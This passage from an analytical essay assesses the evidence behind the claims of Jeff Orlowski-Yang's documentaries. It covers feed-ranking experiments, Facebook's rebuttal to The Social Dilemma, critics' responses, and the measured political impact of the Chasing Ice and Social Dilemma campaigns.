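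To isolate the effect of a ranked feed, researchers have to change it for randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Andrew Guess and colleagues, 2023) describes such an experiment, conducted with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 U.S. election. For three months, a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order. They spent much less time on the platforms, so the film is right that ranking holds attention, but their political polarization did not change significantly. Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, which may have made the two feeds more alike than usual.

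A newer experiment did find an effect on hostility. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users who saw fewer posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hatred of the other party became about two points warmer toward that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became about two points colder.

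The two-point change is small, but it appeared within ten days, and the film is about what happens over a decade. The order of posts can evidently change how people feel about their opponents, but this falls well short of showing that commercial ranking has divided a country. Neither experiment tested teenagers' mental health.

### Facebook's rebuttal

Facebook replied to the film point by point, which companies seldom do with documentaries. Its response, *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020), covers addiction, advertising, algorithms, privacy, polarization, elections and misinformation. Overall, Facebook argued that the film "buries the substance in sensationalism" and relies on people who had left the industry years before.

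On addiction, Facebook denied that it rewards its News Feed teams for increasing the time people spend. It cited a 2018 change that favoured "meaningful social interactions" over things like viral videos and cut use by 50 million hours a day. That is roughly two minutes for each of the about 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily. The change does show that the company would accept some loss of time. But software still ranks such a feed by predicted behaviour, and the interactions it favours can include angry arguments in the comments.

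Some of Facebook's other points don't answer the film's criticisms. Facebook said that it doesn't sell users' information, but Orlowski-Yang's complaint is that it sells access to their attention and the means to influence them. It said that polarization is older than Facebook, which is true, but Facebook could still have made it worse. It also said that most of what people see is everyday content from friends and family, which is a fair correction to the story of Ben, whose feed turns almost entirely to politics.

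Facebook also pointed out that Netflix uses an algorithm to decide who should see *The Social Dilemma*. The film's FAQ, though not addressed to Facebook, argues that Netflix has less reason to keep people watching because subscribers pay the same whether they watch ten hours a day or one hour a week. The distinction was reasonable in 2020, although a service that people rarely use tends to lose subscribers. It became weaker in 2022, when Netflix started selling a cheaper subscription with advertising.

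Orlowski-Yang has answered the argument that this is just advertising, as on television or billboards. He said at the Mizuho event that everybody who drives past a billboard sees the same thing, so people can object if it is inappropriate. Online, a campaign can test thousands of versions of a message on different people, and he mentioned one political advertisement with 60,000 variations. He likened the change to going from "a BB gun to a nuclear weapon". His point about the loss of public scrutiny is a good one, but the number of variations doesn't show how many voters any of them persuaded.

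The company's best objection is that the film includes no current employees and no experts who disagree. Orlowski-Yang had a reason to leave out the companies' spokespeople, since everyone had already heard them. That reason doesn't apply to independent researchers who doubted that the effects were so large, and including one or two of them would have made the film more convincing.

### Reviewers, and the critics who came first

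Reviews were mostly good, but many critics disliked the acted scenes. Casey Newton of *The Verge* thought the ominous piano score gave the film "the feeling of camp". Laura Alvarez Trigo, writing for the PopMeC research blog, found that the film resembled the manipulation it attacks. Irina Raicu, in Santa Clara University's *The Social Dilemma is a half missed opportunity*, argued that the visual choices undermined key messages and may have distracted critics from the important fact that many people who built these products were asking for regulation.

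John Naughton defended the acted scenes in *The Guardian*. He compared users to laboratory rats and said the hardest task for the industry's critics is explaining the experiment to the rats while they are busy with the treats. This is a good argument for making the software visible in some way, but it doesn't show that these scenes portrayed it accurately.

Other critics complained about who was missing. Pranav Malhotra of *Slate* named three scholars who had criticised the industry for years but don't appear in the film: Safiya Noble, Sarah T. Roberts and Siva Vaidhyanathan. The alarm came "a decade or so too late" for specialists, according to *The Psychologist* (2020). The film does include Zuboff, Jaron Lanier and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who had all published books on the subject before its release.

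The human rights lawyer Nani Jansen Reventlow made this complaint to Orlowski-Yang in person at the CPH:DOX festival. She told him that the film had "a very white and privileged perspective" and left out online harassment and governments that use platforms against human rights movements, Screen Daily reported. She also said it left out the good that social media had done, for example for Black Lives Matter. He accepted that he had made an insider's film and recommended others to complement it, such as Ramona S. Diaz's *A Thousand Cuts*. He said he would have drawn on Noble's book, *Algorithms of Oppression*, if he had known about it.

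That candid answer shows the drawback of finding interviewees through college friends. By November 2021 he and Rhodes were saying they would now include more academics, activists and people whom social media had directly harmed, according to Center for Humane Technology's *Behind the Curtain on The Social Dilemma* (2021).

Emmy voters were kinder to the mixture of interviews and drama. The film had seven nominations at the Primetime Emmys in September 2021 and won two. Orlowski-Yang shared the writing award with Davis Coombe and Vickie Curtis, and Coombe won for picture editing. Orlowski-Yang was also nominated for directing. The other four nominations were for best documentary or nonfiction special, cinematography, music and sound editing. He and Rhodes were also nominated for the BAFTA for best documentary.

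### His views on regulation and AI

Orlowski-Yang's calls for regulation grew stronger during 2020. At Sundance in January, he thought the fastest solution was for companies to change how they made their products, and he spoke of bipartisan "smart regulation". In September, he told WBUR that the companies had in effect become public utilities and had to give up the advertising model, by choice or by force.

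Orlowski-Yang saw the attack on the U.S. Capitol on January 6, 2021, as proof of what conspiracy theories on social media could do. "I think we need massive regulation," he said, as quoted in Movieguide's *THE SOCIAL DILEMMA Director Jeff Orlowski Warns Against Big Tech*. The remark probably comes from an interview with the film site Deadline, which the Daily Caller's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Director Says Big Tech Is ‘Separating Us From Reality’* (2021) cites for his comments on the Capitol. He has also argued that unregulated social media can't coexist with a healthy democracy, according to Aspen Institute's *Why Big Social can’t Coexist with Democracy*.

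He has been much less specific about what the rules should be. He wants to protect children and elections and to end advertising based on surveillance, but when *Westword* asked him in 2020 about bills voters should know about, he couldn't name any. Facebook also calls for regulation in its rebuttal, so agreeing that regulation is needed doesn't mean much until someone says what the law would forbid.

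His advice to individuals is milder. He gave up social media after what he considers an addiction, but he told Brown that he wasn't suggesting people delete their accounts. He would have children wait until at least high school to start using social media.

Orlowski-Yang has said little about AI. In the 2020 interview with Brown, he called machine learning a "huge leap forward" because people had never before had programs that improve on their own. He didn't object to the technology itself, and he approved of self-driving cars, which he hoped would reduce accidents and which their users pay for. He doesn't appear to have made any substantial public statement about AI since 2023, and Stanford Magazine's 2026 profile contains no remarks from him on the subject.

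## Audience figures, surveys and campaigns: what the films changed

Most of the evidence that Orlowski-Yang's films changed what people think or do comes from his studio and its partners, and the largest figures are the least informative.

### Audience figures

*Chasing Ice* took $1,328,467 at the box office, according to Doc Society's *#DocImpact 2016* (2016), a report on the film's campaign. At about $8 a ticket, roughly the American average at the time, that comes to about 166,000 admissions. Doc Society puts the total audience at over 25 million, so almost all viewers must have seen the film outside cinemas.

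In *Chasing Ice Chasing Coral*, Samantha Wright, managing director of impact at Exposure Labs, gives an estimate of 15 million television viewers for *Chasing Ice*. Some of them probably saw only a few minutes of the film, because her list of broadcasters includes CNN, which showed only clips, according to Doc Society's timeline. The calving scene has had more than 61 million views on YouTube, by Exposure Labs' count.

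The audience figure usually given for *The Social Dilemma* is 38 million in its first 28 days. Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2020), filed that October, calls these "member households", though some reports call them people. Netflix (2020) had told shareholders in January that a household means an account, counted once someone has chosen a title and watched at least two minutes. Until then it had counted only accounts that watched 70 percent of a film. The new figures were about 35 percent higher on average, so under the old rule the 38 million might have been around 28 million. Engadget's *Netflix changes how it counts viewing popularity, pumps up 'The Witcher'* (2020) pointed out that the new measure doesn't show how many people watched for more than twenty minutes.

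About one Netflix account in five at least started *The Social Dilemma* within a month, a remarkable share for a documentary. Exposure Labs calls it the platform's sixth-most-watched movie of 2020. That ranking can't be right if it counts households, because five other Netflix films had larger audiences in the July to September quarter alone, and *Extraction* had drawn a larger one earlier in the year. The Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action* puts the film's total audience at more than 100 million viewers by 2025 but doesn't explain how they were counted.

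A film that reaches a large audience can have a large effect, but the size of the audience isn't evidence that it did. People who already worry about glaciers or phones are more likely to choose a film about them. Measuring the effect requires knowing what viewers thought before the film and what they would have thought later without it.

### Two surveys

The *Chasing Ice* team tried to measure changes of opinion at early screenings in Colorado. The Natural Hazards Center at the University of Colorado Boulder developed the survey. Wright says the method drew on Yale's "Six Americas", which sorts Americans into six groups by their attitude to climate change, from alarmed to dismissive. Doc Society reports these results:

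| Viewer's position | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely sure that climate change is happening | 61% | 75% |
| Thinks human activity is the main cause, if it is happening | 33.5% | 53.5% |
| Very worried about climate change | 43.9% | 64.7% |
| Considers the problem extremely important personally | 27.8% | 45.9% |

Rises of 14 to 21 points would be impressive for a 75-minute film, but Doc Society doesn't say how many people answered. In an audience of 40, a rise of 14 points would mean about six people. Doc Society also doesn't explain how viewers came to be at the screenings or mention a comparison group. Viewers could easily guess which answers the filmmakers hoped for. Some of the change may be real, but they answered as they left, with the film fresh in their minds, so these figures can't show how much of it lasted.

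Sceptics made up 37.5 percent of the audience on average, and reportedly left feeling "cautious" or "concerned". They said the photography and the glacier calving had influenced them most, and the statistics and Balog's commitment least. If they described their reactions accurately, the footage of the ice persuaded them more than Balog did, though Orlowski-Yang had built the film around him as a sympathetic central figure.

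Doc Society also describes a local activist, who wasn't part of the campaign, filming people as they left his hometown cinema. One of them was a 60-year-old woman who watched Bill O'Reilly on Fox News every day and had told people to leave her house if they mentioned global warming. She now wanted to apologise to everyone she had talked out of believing in it. The video is good evidence that the film changed her mind, at least that day, but one interview chosen by an activist can't show how often this happened.

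For *The Social Dilemma*, Exposure Labs cites a survey of 3,000 participants by the University of Southern California's Norman Lear Center. Nine out of ten viewers reportedly took at least one campaign action after watching, such as attending an event, hosting a screening, signing a petition or joining a volunteer group. The studio doesn't explain how the center recruited the participants or whether it also surveyed people who hadn't seen the film.

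The survey result can't plausibly describe Netflix's audience. Nine-tenths of 38 million households is about 34 million, while the studio counts a little over 8,000 community screenings in its whole campaign. The survey most likely reached people already in contact with the campaign, perhaps through its mailing lists or events. Anyone recruited at an event would have taken one of the listed actions by attending.

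A better test would randomly assign people to watch either the film or an unrelated one, then question both groups weeks later. The experiments on social media feeds also used random assignment.

### The Ohio tour

The *Chasing Ice* campaign had a budget of $1.2 million, almost twice the $650,000 in cash that the film cost to make. The best-known part was a 2014 tour of Ohio's 12th congressional district, in the center of the state. The campaign team wanted to change the public position of the district's Republican congressman, Pat Tiberi, who appeared on lists of climate change deniers. The team chose him with help from several environmental groups and Organizing for Action, which Barack Obama's supporters had formed to promote his agenda.

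The plan assumed that Republicans kept quiet about climate change because they feared losing their seats. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, had lost his in 2010 after telling a radio host that he believed humans were contributing to climate change (Breslow, 2012, *Bob Inglis*). The team thought Tiberi would speak more freely if his own voters promised to support him. That looked feasible because 78 percent of people in the core of the district already believed in man-made climate change.

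The team moved to Ohio in February and organised or joined more than 90 events over three months. They handed out 5,500 DVDs and worked with about 70 local partners, including farming groups, schools and churches. After each screening, they asked people to write Tiberi a friendly message on the back of a poster, then photographed them with it and posted the pictures online. At one screening, a pastor led a prayer that Tiberi would acknowledge the science.

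*Our Impact*, on the *Chasing Ice* website, puts attendance at the district screenings at nearly 10,000, while Exposure Labs puts it at more than 13,000. Doc Society's more detailed account lists about 9,500 attendees, or 1.25 percent of the district's population, and 13,000 constituents who took part in the online campaign. Exposure Labs probably used the online figure for the screenings, so 9,500 is the better number.

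Tiberi's position moved. In 2009 he had told the *Columbus Dispatch* that he was "not a climate scientist" and that scientists in central Ohio had offered him "a full spectrum of opinions". On April 24, 2014, he released a statement that began "A global problem requires a global solution." He said an effective solution needed every country to take part, and that he "would like to see us address climate change in a balanced manner".

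Five years earlier he had treated climate change as an open question, and he now treated it as a problem to deal with. But Wright goes too far when she writes that he acknowledged it as man-made, because the statement doesn't mention the cause. Opponents of American climate laws also often argue that every country must act together, so his insistence on joint action committed him to very little.

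Tiberi was also under pressure from groups unconnected with the tour. Mother Jones' *Obama's Organizing for Action Video Targets Climate Sceptics in Congress* (2013) reported that Organizing for Action had launched a campaign to shame climate deniers in Congress a year earlier. One of its Ohio volunteers, Pamela Jackson, wrote to Tiberi shortly after the screenings, and Natural Habitat Adventures' *Climate Change and a Changed Congressman* presents his statement as the reply to her letter. The film campaign's own account, reproduced in Actipedia's *Dear Congressman Tiberi*, says he answered "numerous constituents" as well as the film team. The Morrow County Sentinel reported that members of Citizens' Climate Lobby, which wants a fee on carbon emissions, had been meeting him and his staff since 2013.

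Organizing for Action's volunteers took a new report from the UN's climate panel to the offices of more than 130 members of Congress who denied climate change, and asked for a response. Only Tiberi's office gave one, according to Doc Society. This is one good argument that the tour made a difference, since the other offices faced the same request without months of local screenings. The comparison is rough, because the team had picked Tiberi as a moderate whose voters mostly agreed with them, which made him more likely than most to answer anyway.

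Tiberi's votes changed much less than his words. League of Conservation Voters' *Pat Tiberi* records one pro-environment vote out of 27 in 2013, two out of 35 in 2014, one out of 35 in 2015 and none in 2016 or 2017. The average House Republican scored 5 percent in 2016, according to HuffPost. Tiberi had scored 38 percent in 2008 and 29 percent in 2009, the year of his sceptical remarks. Congress votes on different bills each year and the scores cover all environmental issues, so small changes mean little, but nothing in these scores suggests that he was converted. Less than two months after his statement, he signed a letter to the Environmental Protection Agency that Vote Smart's *Pat Tiberi's Public Statements on Issue* lists as "Reverse Proposed Carbon Emissions Regulation".

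Exposure Labs also credits the tour with his later decision to join the Climate Solutions Caucus, a bipartisan group in the House, "as a vocal advocate". He joined more than three years after the tour, apparently in 2017. The Delaware Gazette describes a more immediate cause, which was contact with Citizens' Climate Lobby. The group met him that May and brought local business representatives to see him in July, and he joined before a planned follow-up meeting in Washington. He told the paper that the caucus wanted solutions that were "effective, pro-jobs and bipartisan". He left Congress in January 2018.

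Doc Society nevertheless wrote of the tour's "unprecedented political impact". In 2016 it gave *Chasing Ice* one of five Doc Impact Awards, which require "significant and measurable social impact", and *Chasing Coral* later won one too. The awards weren't independent, because Doc Society, then called BRITDOC, had helped to fund the *Chasing Ice* campaign, and it later became the studio's partner in the Climate Story Lab. Its report on *Chasing Ice* also misdates the film's 2012 Sundance award, giving 2013 on one page and 2014 on another.

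### Solar power in South Carolina

For *Chasing Coral*, the studio tried to influence a state legislature with the method it had used in Ohio. From 2017 it worked with Conservation Voters of South Carolina, an advocacy group, to show *Chasing Coral* and other films in nine state House districts. Audiences again posted messages to their representatives, this time in support of solar energy. The legislature later passed the Energy Freedom Act, meant to make solar power more affordable, and Exposure Labs says the tour helped secure its "unanimous passage".

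The unanimous vote makes this claim harder to test. South Carolina's House has 124 members, and if those from districts without screenings voted the same way as those from the nine districts on the tour, the vote can't be used to tell whether the screenings had any effect. They may have helped earlier by persuading doubtful Republicans to let the bill advance, but showing this would require evidence from the legislators.

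Some of the studio's other claims for *Chasing Coral* rely on timing alone. It notes that the U.S. House passed a bill on ocean acidification after a screening in June 2019. It also credits the film with leading the color company Pantone to choose "Living Coral" as its color of 2019.

### Hearings, a bill and a lawsuit

The political claims for *The Social Dilemma* are bigger. Exposure Labs says that congressional hearings with technology executives repeatedly used its briefing material. The material may well have supplied some questions, but the film didn't start the hearings. Congress questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in April 2018, and Tristan Harris testified to the Senate in June 2019, more than a year before the film's Netflix release.

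The studio also says its campaign helped to bring about the Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, a bill introduced in January 2022 to restrict advertising that relies on people's personal data. An early version of The Social Dilemma's *Take Action* page invited visitors to join "dozens of organizations" that were already calling for a ban, and a later version asked them to follow the bill's progress. The campaign publicised the idea, but it joined an existing movement, and Congress didn't pass the bill.

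The Center for Humane Technology makes the strongest claim about the film's legal impact. It says that 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over features that they say addict children, and that they "directly cited" the film as a catalyst. The number is right, although 33 sued together in federal court and the rest separately. But the center doesn't quote any of the attorneys general or name a document in which they cite the film. Its page also looks unfinished, as a list of groups that the film inspired ends in "TK", an editor's mark for text to come. The center described the litigation as ongoing in 2025.

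A more obvious cause of the legal action is the internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released in the autumn of 2021. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation that November. Haugen's documents recorded what the company knew, so a prosecutor can use them in ways that a documentary with acted scenes can't be used. The film may still have made the public and officials readier to believe her. The center similarly says the film "laid the cultural groundwork" for legal action, which is plausible but very hard to test.

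The film's benefit to the center itself is easier to believe, because the film featured all three of the center's founders and was seen in tens of millions of homes. After the release, the center's podcast became Apple's top technology podcast, and more than 4,000 people attended its 16 online events, according to The Social Dilemma's *Impact Highlights*, a campaign report covering September 2020 to January 2021. The campaign also says the film helped the center find new funding.

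### Daniel Kwan and *The AI Doc*

Daniel Kwan, who won an Oscar as co-director of *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, saw *The Social Dilemma* and later became a producer of *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about artificial intelligence that opened in March 2026. His worries about technology became urgent after he saw Orlowski-Yang's film, according to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*. That is the reporter's summary of an interview. In the quotes, Kwan calls social media "sort of like the baby AI" and says it "funneled" him into the debate about AI, but he doesn't name the film.

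Harris probably deserves as much of the credit. He had impressed Kwan in *The Social Dilemma*, Den of Geek calls his warnings about AI "the real eye-opener", and he is a central subject of the new film. Most likely, Orlowski-Yang's film introduced Kwan to Harris's ideas and Harris persuaded him about AI. Kwan's team, unlike Orlowski-Yang's, also interviewed people who still run the industry, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.
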